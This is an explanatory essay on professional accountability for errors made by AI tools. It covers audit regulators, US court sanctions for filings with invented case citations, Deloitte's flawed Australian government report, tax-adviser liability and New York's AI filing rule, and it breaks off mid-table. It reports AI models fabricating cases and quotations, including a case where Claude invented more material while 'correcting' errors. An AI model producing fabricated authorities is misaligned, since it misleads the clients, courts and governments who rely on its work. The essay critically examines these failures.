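In its *Thematic Review* (2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined the automated tools of the six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC). All six tested tools before releasing them to audit teams. Afterwards, they mainly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically for licensing purposes. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality.

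The FRC's review led to headlines such as caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025). That headline is accurate but easy to misread, because most of the tools, which included ordinary data analysis of journal entries and revenue, were not what people now mean by AI. The firms used generative AI only for tools such as staff chatbots, and the FRC collected its evidence from spring 2024 onwards, so the review is weak evidence of how the firms monitor AI today. Still, a firm that counts only users can't tell whether a tool finds more errors or makes its auditors less careful.

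In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and AI agents in audits. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of a tool's output, its patterns of failure and its effect on audit quality, and retesting the tool when an update materially changes its performance. The wording is mild, stating that monitoring "may provide valuable information" and letting the firm decide how much to do.

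The FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, says its role is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms rather than the algorithms themselves, according to City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (July 2026) said that technology brings new risks and that firms' quality systems should adapt to them. The FRC also expects companies to keep effective oversight and control when they use AI to prepare their accounts, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026).

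The March guidance includes two invented examples that differ in how much human checking remains. In one, a language model summarizes the minutes of a company's board meetings, but the auditor must still read the minutes. This is the safest way to catch omissions, but it takes up much of the time the summary might have saved. The tool mainly helps by directing the auditor's attention to the parts that matter most.

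In the other example, a model searches a company's contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refund terms or contingent payments. Software turns these signs into a risk score, and auditors examine every contract above a threshold. Nobody reviews the model's classification of each contract. The audit firm relies mostly on its tests of the tool before release. The model can also refer doubtful cases to a person, and auditors should watch for anything it has missed.

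If the model is good at spotting risk, checking the contracts it rates as high-risk should find more errors than checking a random sample of the same size. But the 59-entry calculation doesn't apply, because the contracts were not chosen at random. Finding no errors in 59 high-risk contracts gives no statistical assurance about the ones below the threshold. A firm could test those by also checking a random sample of them, as lawyers do with documents their software has rejected.

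## Filing without reading: Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Samples, commentaries and citation checkers help only if somebody acts on them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer filed three papers with false citations within seven weeks, including two after he had been warned. The court then entered judgment against his client without deciding whether the client's defense had merit.

### The June brief

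Flycatcher, a toy business, had sued many companies and individuals for trademark infringement and for fostering the sale of stolen goods. On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one defendant, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes the brief as "peppered with false citations". Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. Several others were real but did not contain the words the brief attributed to them.

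Joel MacMull, the lawyer for a co-defendant, Top Experience, was the first to notice the errors. Two days after the filing, he emailed Feldman a list of them, asked him to withdraw the brief and warned that he would otherwise have to tell the court. Feldman answered that he could not verify some citations because he had given up a database subscription, and he asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely wrote that he had already notified the court. MacMull notified the court himself on 26 June.

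### Two more filings

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not strike the brief and sanction him. In his answer of 11 July, he invoked the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, quoted Ray Bradbury at length, and included another false citation. He contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision about invented cases, and appeared to quote the decision, but the words aren't in it. Failla searched for them on Google and found them in an article on a law firm's website.

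On 18 July she told Feldman that he had to know how to confirm without AI that a case exists. Three weeks later, while waiting for his hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. One of the two references he gave leads to a criminal appeal, and the other to a dispute about a federal rule on pet stores. He had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter. MacMull caught this error too.

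### Google, then three rounds of AI

At the hearing on 22 August, Feldman described under oath how he had prepared the June brief. He looked for cases in vLex, a research service with some AI features, and then on Google Scholar and Google. Next he ran some of the arguments through vLex again, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [it] through AI to check again". He did not check the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he hadn't had time to go.

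Feldman suspected that the automated checks had introduced the false citations. Failla found his account incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the cases. Feldman's account would hardly have helped him even if true, because it means he let software change the citations and then filed the result without reading it.

One round of review, rather than three, would probably have been enough if the tool had looked up each case. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 with search tools identified every nonexistent case. Feldman had told MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations, and repeating a check doesn't help if it can't detect the error. A lawyer in a class action used about six AI tools to check one another and still cited a case that did not exist, according to Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026). Another lawyer's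 filing, drafted with three tools, contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings, according to Sugar's *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (2026).

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to any lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case, no matter who wrote it. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that, "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief" after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The lawyer doesn't certify that the arguments are right, so a lawyer who has read everything and still loses has complied with the rule.

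The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, said in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that a reasonable inquiry requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they cite and so make sure that these exist and are valid. A fake opinion is not existing law, and a lawyer who hasn't read an opinion can't know whether it supports the argument. Failla therefore concluded that Feldman would have violated Rule 11 even if his whole account had been true.

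Reading the cited cases does not reveal what the AI left out. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to review AI output for missing controlling authority as well as misstatements.

Under her circuit's law, Failla could impose sanctions on her own initiative only if she found both a violation and subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer knew or intended. She found bad faith partly through conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and choosing not to find out. She wrote that Feldman either knew or was aware of a high probability that using AI as he did would produce faulty citations. She concluded that he knew of this risk when he wrote the first brief, and she had told him of it herself before the second and third filings. On this reasoning, a judge can find bad faith without proof that the lawyer knew that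 any particular case was fake.

Courts elsewhere may require less before sanctioning a lawyer. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal court in Mississippi applied an objective standard to Rule 11, so a lawyer who sincerely trusts an AI tool can still violate the rule and be sanctioned.

### Default judgment, then a bill

Courts in Failla's circuit generally weigh five factors before they end a case as a punishment: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, whether the conduct harmed others, whether it was part of a pattern, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it is likely to continue. Failla decided all five against Feldman and called the pattern the most remarkable element. She also said she did not object to the use of AI as such. On 5 February 2026 she entered a default judgment against Affable, which means Flycatcher won its claims against the company without having to prove them.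 She left the amount of damages for later.

On 9 October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 in fees and costs that MacMull had requested, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She accepted an hourly rate of $575 but cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practiced alone and had limited means. The figures imply that MacMull claimed about 73 hours. When Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary, Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations by the other lawyers in a case. She also noted that Feldman had given MacMull's side the "runaround" over payment, according to Eslinger's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026).

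### Four partners in Illinois

Feldman worked alone, but having colleagues doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the cases. In January 2025 a jury in Chicago awarded $24 million to two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in public housing. The housing authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, asked the court to overturn or reduce the award. Its motion relied on *Mack v. Anderson*, a decision that did not exist.

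The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025) describes how the case passed review. Danielle Malaty, a partner, used ChatGPT for research and drafting and did not read the cases it supplied. She sent her work to a second partner and knew that others would review it. A third partner, an appellate specialist, led the team. A fourth, Larry Mason, signed the motion. He told the judge that he had looked for typos and factual mistakes and that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. An assistant filed it on a template that already contained his electronic signature.

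Each review may have made the others seem less necessary. Malaty relied on the partners who would review after her, and Mason relied on those who had reviewed before him. The judge accepted that it might be implausible to expect Mason to read every case. But *Mack* was a newly discovered decision in the firm's favor, on a point Mason had lost repeatedly at trial. The judge thought a reasonable inquiry would have included reading at least that one. This suggests that a reviewer who can't read everything could sensibly start with the authority that helps most.

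The plaintiffs reported in May that they could not find *Mack*. At a hearing 58 days later, Mason said three times that the problem was limited to one case. The plaintiffs' lawyer then found 14 places in the motion where a real case did not support the claim it was cited for. For example, the motion said that the Illinois Supreme Court had upheld a reduction of damages in a case where it had expressly refused to reduce them. Two earlier filings contained more errors, including a second invented case. The firm blamed AI only for the two invented cases, and the judge remarked that misuse of a new technology did not explain the rest. Some of those other errors may have been ordinary human ones, which a review aimed only at AI use would miss.

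Under Illinois's Rule 137, as under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The rule applies only to the signer, so the judge ordered Mason to pay $10,000 but did not sanction Malaty, who had already lost her job. Goldberg Segalla, which had accepted responsibility, had to pay $49,500. The total equals 59.5 hours of the opposing lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour.

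### A correction and a policy

In the Louisiana injury case, *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, the law clerk's check caught errors, but nobody repeated it after Claude made its corrections. The judge commended the lawyer for his candor but found it "difficult to fathom" that he had trusted the tool that had just failed, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). The lawyer now plans to have someone with a law degree check every citation and quotation before filing, which would have caught the errors in *Brooks*.

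A month before the ruling, Lowe's accused the whole firm, not just one lawyer, of an "unchecked habit of misstating law", according to *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm* (Mealey's, 2026). This is an opponent's allegation, but the Illinois case shows why an opponent might look further after finding one false citation.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. The city's papers contained four and the plaintiff's two. On each side, a lawyer from another state had used AI and a local lawyer had signed without checking. The city's local lawyer had not seen the papers, because he had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he had not read.

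The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm with a written policy that required lawyers to verify the output of its research software. She didn't follow it. The court counted the policy against her because it showed that she had known the risk. It also found that she knew the software did not cover Mississippi law. The firm apparently left each lawyer to decide whether to comply with the policy, and nothing prevented her from filing without the check. A firm could instead require that a copy of every cited case be in the file before anyone submits the brief. The court used much the same test when it ordered all four lawyers to produce the cases they had cited, and they couldn't.

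The lead lawyer also pointed out that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. The court gave her no credit for this. It quoted an Alabama judge who had called such a result "a stroke of pure luck" and warned that leniency would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use AI without checking. That seems right, because the other side still has to search for a case that doesn't exist, and a lawyer who feels sure of the law is sometimes wrong.

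### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 1,870 cases worldwide on 11 August 2026, according to Sugar. Williams cites a figure of more than 2,290, which may be a later count of the same database. In February, 239 of the cases involved lawyers in the United States, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Many of the others involve people who represent themselves.

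These numbers can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. An error enters the database only if somebody notices it and a court writes about it, so the true number must be higher. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings in which lawyers used AI without incident, which the database doesn't count. One entry may stand for a single false quotation or for many. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York court found 23 invented authorities in five filings.

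The database's growth is hard to interpret for the same reasons. More lawyers use AI each year, and more opponents and judges look for its mistakes, so the count could rise even if each lawyer who uses AI were becoming more careful.

### Do sanctions change behavior?

Judges doubt that the sanctions so far have been enough. The Illinois judge wrote in December 2025 that earlier orders "have not stemmed the tide", and the Fifth Circuit wrote two months later that the problem "shows no sign of abating". In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case because she thought a fine and a reprimand would not be enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). Their firm had repeatedly warned its staff about AI. Within nine months she was dealing with hallucinated cases from another firm in *Rivera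 v. Triad Properties*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) describes.

Some lawyers continue even after getting in trouble themselves. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers* apologized at a hearing in January 2026, then filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy court that March. In another New York case, a lawyer whom courts had repeatedly sanctioned used quotation marks 17 times around words that were not in the cases he cited. He called them paraphrases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026).

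Such cases show that sanctions don't stop everyone, but they are poor evidence of how sanctions affect lawyers in general. A lawyer who reads about *Flycatcher* and then checks every citation won't appear in a court order. A court could measure the effect of sanctions better by looking up the cases cited in a random sample of filings each year. If the share of filings with invented cases fell, sanctions might be part of the reason, although better AI models could cause the same decline.

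The fines alone give lawyers little incentive to read the cases. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of each of 60 cases and can't bill the client for it. At $575 an hour, those ten hours are worth $5,750, far more than the $1,000 fine in *Brooks*. Even an award the size of Feldman's would have an expected cost of only about $3,900 if the chance of getting caught were one in ten. Losing a job or a license is much worse, and courts increasingly threaten lawyers' licenses. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers. But a severe penalty has little effect on a lawyer who believes the AI's answer is correct, as the lawyer in *Brooks* did, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*.

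Much of the cost also falls on other people:

| Case | Lawyers | Clients | Opponents and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher* | $38,877.59 | Default judgment | About 73 hours for a co-defendant's lawyer |
| *Jordan* | $59,500 for the signer and the firm | Lost the argument that the damages were excessive | 59.5 hours for the plaintiffs' lawyer, and weeks or months of delay |
| *Withers* | $8,000 in fines, and two lawyers barred from the court for two years | Both lost their lawyers | Canceled trial |

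Affable could hardly have checked its lawyer's citations. The law binds clients to what their lawyers do, and Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out. It would then have to pay for a second lawsuit to recover what it lost in the first. A client may not know there is a problem. In *Rivera*, the judge found that the lawyer had lied about keeping his clients informed. Removing the lawyer, as the Sixth Circuit did in *United States v. Farris*, punishes the person who failed to check and usually leaves the client able to defend the case. Failla considered lesser sanctions, but Feldman's conduct after each warning convinced her that they would not work.

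Paying people who find errors seems more promising than raising fines, because it makes getting caught more likely. MacMull's award does this, and the National Law Review suggests it may encourage other lawyers to look for errors. It could also encourage careless accusations. The New York lawyer with the 17 false quotations accused his opponent, the entertainment company Roc Nation, of 40 errors of the same kind. He had used an AI-assisted citation checker, which in one instance searched for a quotation in the wrong case, a Supreme Court decision that Roc Nation had mentioned only in the later history of the case it cited. The judge then had to verify the quotations and citations in two of Roc Nation's motions herself.

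## Errors in an accounting firm's work: Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every citation, but few readers of a consultant's report have one. In 2025 Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, gave the Australian government a report that cited invented books and quoted words a judge never wrote. Neither Deloitte's own review nor the government's comments on the draft caught these errors.

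### The report and its false sources

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework uses software to penalize jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte examined this system from December 2024 to June 2025, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The work included comparing the software's code with the legislation, and the fee was about A$440,000. In the final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte found defects in the system and said its rules were hard to trace back to the law. The department published the report on 14 August, according to a statement quoted by Region.

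Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the media. The first was a book supposedly written by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge said it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story. Emails and checklists released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list many more:

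| What the report cited | What exists |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink, in six footnotes | Blog posts by Crawford with similar titles |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from social security | No such article |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney on "automating compliance" | An article by Carney in the same journal issue, with a different title |
| A speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | A Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, but no speech that the department could find |
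| Words of "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order | An order by Justice Davies without those words or paragraphs |

The court order came from Deanna Amato's case against the government over "robodebt", an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. Rudge considered the false quotation worse than the invented books because the report was in effect auditing whether the department obeyed the law. Searching the order for the quoted words would have shown within a minute that the quotation was false.

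### What Deloitte disclosed

On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the academic sources. Deloitte drafted a reply for the press saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It also assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the Amato quotation, which was in the main text.

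Deloitte explained the cause on 2 September, in a letter that the Department of Finance released. The employment department had agreed to let the team analyze code with a tool based on ChatGPT. But just before issuing the report, the team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format" the citations, using a full list of sources.

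A model formatting footnotes may invent a plausible title to complete a citation. Nobody worried about this, perhaps because formatting footnotes sounds harmless. MyAssist also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were already old models by then.

In a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused the errors. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted its team broke the firm's policy on telling clients about AI.

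The corrected report includes a new passage about AI, but Deloitte says it covers the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved, and not the tools that produced the false citations.

### Did the conclusions change?

Deloitte corrected the citations, revised the Amato summary and issued a new version dated 26 September. It removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the fee. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

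Deloitte and the department both said that the recommendations had not changed. Keeping them may be justified, since an invented book has no bearing on whether software has a defect, and the team had examined the code itself. But that doesn't resolve the complaint that readers can't tell what the report's claims about law and policy are based on.

Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more real ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. This suggested to Rudge that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

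Deloitte's first list of corrections supports this. The six footnotes to Crawford's nonexistent book had cited various pages, and Deloitte replaced them all with the same book chapter, without page numbers. It replaced the invented article on social security with two articles, one by the same author about the Australian Information Commissioner's office and one by different authors. If the AI had garbled a complete list of sources, one would expect the team to restore the originals. A source found afterwards can still support a claim, but somebody has to read it to check that it does.

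Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that confirmed the findings. Deloitte called the review independent, but an outsider would have to redo some of the analysis to determine whether the conclusions hold. The released letters do not mention anyone doing this.

### Four chances to catch the errors

The people who put the citations into the report had the first chance to catch the errors. Deloitte told the finance department that the whole team had learned to compare AI output with its sources, and that the team's review had corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter of apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if somebody read the footnotes without opening the sources.

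The partner in charge could hardly have checked every footnote, but could have asked who had. The final report had about 140 footnotes, and at ten minutes each, checking them would have taken one person around 24 hours, a small part of a A$440,000 job. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story, later reported that the partner was leaving the firm. The head of the employment department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff.

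A quality reviewer from outside the team would have been the third chance to catch the errors. The released letters don't show whether there was one, so it's unclear whether that check failed or never happened.

The department, as Deloitte's client, had the last chance to catch the invented references and came close to doing so. On 1 July, with one more day scheduled for comments, it sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine of them about broken links in footnotes. Someone had clicked on links, but the invented books and articles had none, so this check could not reveal them.

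After the story broke, the department checked the sources one by one but still missed errors. Two footnotes gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's report, and the department marked one as an error and the other as accurate. It also accepted a link that ended with the department's own domain name repeated several times, which looks like it was left over from a copied ChatGPT answer. The checklist mostly recorded whether sources existed and were cited with the right details, not whether they supported the report's claims.

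### Later reports by large firms

A C$1.6 million health workforce plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm prepared for Newfoundland and Labrador also contained nonexistent citations, at least four of them, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. According to Canadian Accountant, Deloitte later admitted that AI had generated the citations, and the province added safeguards to its contract templates in January 2026.

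In 2026 the government of Western Australia demanded its money back for a A$166,000 Deloitte report on merging universities. The report contained invented references and wrong totals. In one scenario, costs of A$514 million and A$145 million were added up to A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarizes a Guardian story. It's not clear that AI caused the wrong totals, but anyone could have caught them with a spreadsheet.

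This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI for research, summaries and proofreading. Such a disclosure warns the client to be careful, but it doesn't verify the work. Western Australia suspended Deloitte from most of its government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, has accused the other three Big Four accounting firms of similar errors. Its best-documented example is an EY Canada report on loyalty program fraud, where GPTZero found that 16 of 27 citations led to nonexistent sources. EY took the report down, according to Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026).

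### Clinco v. Commissioner

The tax authority is usually the one reader of tax advice with both the means and the motive to check it. *A recipe for sanctions*, by Kaitlin Newkirk and Sarah Webber in the Journal of Accountancy, describes the case of Peter Clinco, who co-owned a restaurant. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) added up bank deposits and concluded that his 2015 tax return had left out more than $2.2 million of the restaurant's receipts. It also rejected $56,798 in depreciation deductions. Clinco challenged the IRS in the US Tax Court and lost.

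One of his arguments was that the IRS's notice was invalid because nobody had signed it by hand. His lawyer cited four cases for this, and Judge Mark Holmes found that three did not exist and had probably come from AI:

| Cited case | What is on that page |
|---|---|
| *Cacchillo*, 130 T.C. 132 | *Porter*, on relief for innocent spouses |
| *Miller*, 57 T.C. 440 | *Winfield Manufacturing*, which doesn't mention such notices |
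| *Tefel*, 118 T.C. 324 | *Hillman*, on management fees |

Each reference leads to a page in a real case, so a program that checked only whether the page existed would have passed all three. In its own brief, the IRS pointed out the errors. Clinco's lawyer did not correct them, and cited one of the cases again in a later list of authorities.

Holmes wrote that filing a brief with fictitious cases "is a recipe for sanctions", but he imposed none. The judge in *Flycatcher* applied Rule 11, but the Tax Court's closest equivalent to that rule covers only pleadings. Lawyers in the Tax Court must still follow the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid knowingly false statements of law and require lawyers to correct false statements they made earlier.

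Newkirk and Webber write that *Clinco* appears to be the first Tax Court case to address possible AI hallucinations. But Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), by the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva, mentions another, *Thomas v. Commissioner*, in which the court struck out a memorandum with fabricated cases.

### What a tax adviser answers for

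Most tax advice never reaches a court. Circular 230, a set of Treasury regulations, governs the lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. Section 10.22 requires them to use due diligence in preparing tax returns and in checking that what they tell the IRS and their clients is correct. The IRS can seek to have violators censured, suspended or disbarred.

Under the same section, advisers are presumed to have been diligent in relying on another person's work if they took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. This presumption probably doesn't protect an adviser who relies on a language model, because a model isn't a person. Advisers may generally rely in good faith on facts from their clients, unless the facts seem wrong or incomplete. An adviser can therefore usually rely on a client's statement of who received a gift, but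 can't rely on an AI's statement of the law on gifts without checking it.

Section 6694 of the tax code adds financial penalties for people who prepare returns or refund claims for pay. It has two levels:

| Conduct | Penalty per return or claim |
|---|---|
| The preparer knew or should have known of an unreasonable position that understated the tax | $1,000 or 50% of the preparer's fee for it, whichever is greater |
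| The preparer understated the tax willfully, or disregarded the rules recklessly or intentionally | $5,000 or 75% of that fee, whichever is greater |

A position is normally unreasonable if it lacks substantial authority, and treatises don't count as authority. If the return discloses the position, a reasonable basis is enough, but tax shelters have to meet a stricter test. A preparer can avoid the penalty for an unreasonable position by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Good office procedures help show this, because one factor in the regulations is whether the preparer's normal practice would rarely let such an error through.

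The test under section 6694 is whether authority exists, regardless of what the preparer cited. A preparer who relied on an invented case for a correct deduction would owe nothing under that section. The court in *Withers*, by contrast, gave a lawyer no credit for being right by luck. Still, a preparer who makes little or no effort to find out what the rule is can be considered reckless, and copying an AI's answer without opening the statute comes close to that.

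### Who pays when the tool is wrong

Suppose an adviser charges $3,000 for a return and, relying on an AI tool, claims a deduction that doesn't exist, so the client underpays tax by $40,000. The client still has to pay that tax, and may owe a 20% penalty of $8,000 plus interest. The adviser may owe $1,500 under section 6694, or $5,000 if the adviser was reckless. The client can sue the adviser for the $8,000.

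The adviser will probably recover little of this from the vendor. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the output is correct and limit damages, often to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, an adviser whose tool costs $2,000 a year could recover at most about $2,000, and only by proving that the vendor broke the contract. David Wong, chief product officer of Thomson Reuters, said in an online question session that liability "has always sat with the professional" and that AI doesn't change this. Otto Schmidt likewise tells users of Answers that they bear the responsibility.

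This arrangement is reasonable when the adviser could have found the error by opening a source. It is less reasonable when the vendor's database lacks a recent amendment, because the vendor can discover the omission with far less effort than thousands of customers can.

Professional liability insurance normally covers negligent advice, whichever tool the adviser used, unless the policy contains an exclusion. Some insurers have started writing exclusions for AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a very broad one for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. Under such a clause, an adviser could lose cover for a mistake made by AI, even though the policy would cover the same mistake by a junior colleague. Advisers therefore need to read their policies, which may not cover fines and penalties either.

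Accounting firms limit their own liability too. Deloitte's letters to the Australian government state that a scheme under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte also accepts no duty of care to anyone but the government. A jobseeker who lost a payment because of a mistake in the review would find it hard to sue the firm.

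### The signer or the firm?

Newkirk and Webber think existing duties cover AI. The professional standards of the American Institute of CPAs, for example, let members rely on tools but leave them responsible for the work. Siva likewise calls verification a duty that an adviser can't delegate. This view has the advantages of giving a particular person a reason to open the source and of applying whichever technology produced the error.

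Others want to hold firms responsible. When the Deloitte partner left, the Australian senator Barbara Pocock said "removing one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. The finance department asked Deloitte how it knew its other reports didn't contain similar errors, a question no single partner could answer. Siva, too, warns that controls designed for isolated mistakes are inadequate when errors multiply.

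This seems the stronger position for large firms, because the firm chooses the AI tools, sets the deadlines and decides whether to pay someone to check footnotes. US law already adopts it in part. Under the regulations for section 6694, the IRS can penalize a firm as well as the preparer if the firm lacked reasonable review procedures or recklessly disregarded the ones it had. Circular 230 also makes the people who run a firm's tax practice responsible for adequate procedures.

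Australia's government has similar powers over its suppliers. Its code of conduct requires them to prevent misconduct, and those that breach it can lose a contract, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). In December 2025 the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

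The refund alone gave Deloitte little reason to change, since the firm kept more than three quarters of the fee. Western Australia's three-month suspension is probably a better incentive, because it threatens the income of partners who had nothing to do with the report, and they can insist that somebody check the next one.

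## New York's review rule and trials of human reviewers

Part 161 of the New York courts' rules, in force since 1 June 2026, lets lawyers and litigants write court papers with AI but holds whoever signs a paper responsible for its errors. This protects clients and courts only if signers catch the errors. So far, trials with law students have mostly measured the speed and quality of their work with AI, which doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they notice.

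### What a filer certifies

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains Part 161, which allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare briefs, affidavits, pleadings and similar papers in civil and criminal cases. They don't have to tell the court, because they have the same duties whether or not they used AI. The policy does not cover evidence.

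The detailed requirements are in a model rule in the appendix, which applies only where a court adopts it. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI for a court paper has to do three things:

- understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, including the risk of invented citations
- review the paper carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material"
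- certify, by signing, that they have done the review and that the paper contains no such material

A court may sanction anyone who fails to do this. The rule is optional, which is easy to miss because the New York Unified Court System's June 2026 notice to lawyers presented the duty to review as part of Part 161 itself. A lawyer who appears before several judges is safer assuming that the rule applies everywhere.

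The certificate is stricter in one way than Rule 11, which covers only what the lawyer believes after a reasonable inquiry. The model rule doesn't include that limit, so a lawyer who carefully checks 60 citations but overlooks one invented case has still certified something false.

But the certificate covers only invented material. Westlaw's AI cited *Robers* for the opposite of its holding, but *Robers* is a real case, so a lawyer who repeated that error might not breach the certificate. Leaving out a controlling judgment wouldn't breach it. A lawyer's other duties may cover both errors, but the model rule focuses on invented material, which is the easiest kind of error to find.

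### Checking in proportion to the task

Williams explains that under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory ethics opinion from 2024, how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the specific task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and may draw on other people's expertise.

The principle is sensible, since a summary of a lawyer's own meeting notes doesn't need the same scrutiny as a brief. It's harder to say how much testing gives a reasonable basis. By the arithmetic of audit sampling, a lawyer who has checked 50 of a tool's contract summaries and found no mistakes can rule out an error rate above about 6%. An error rate of up to 6% may be acceptable for internal notes but not for court filings.

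The result also applies only to that task. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones. The tool may fail at the new task in ways the lawyer has never seen, and a new version of the model may behave differently even on the old task.

### Two rates, not one

Williams measures appropriate reliance by two rates: how often a reviewer accepts correct output, and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output.

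Suppose an AI drafts 100 statements for a brief, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Three reviewers might do as follows:

| Reviewer | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements caught | Correct decisions | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 90 | 10 |
| Skims | 88 of 90 (98%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 92 | 6 |
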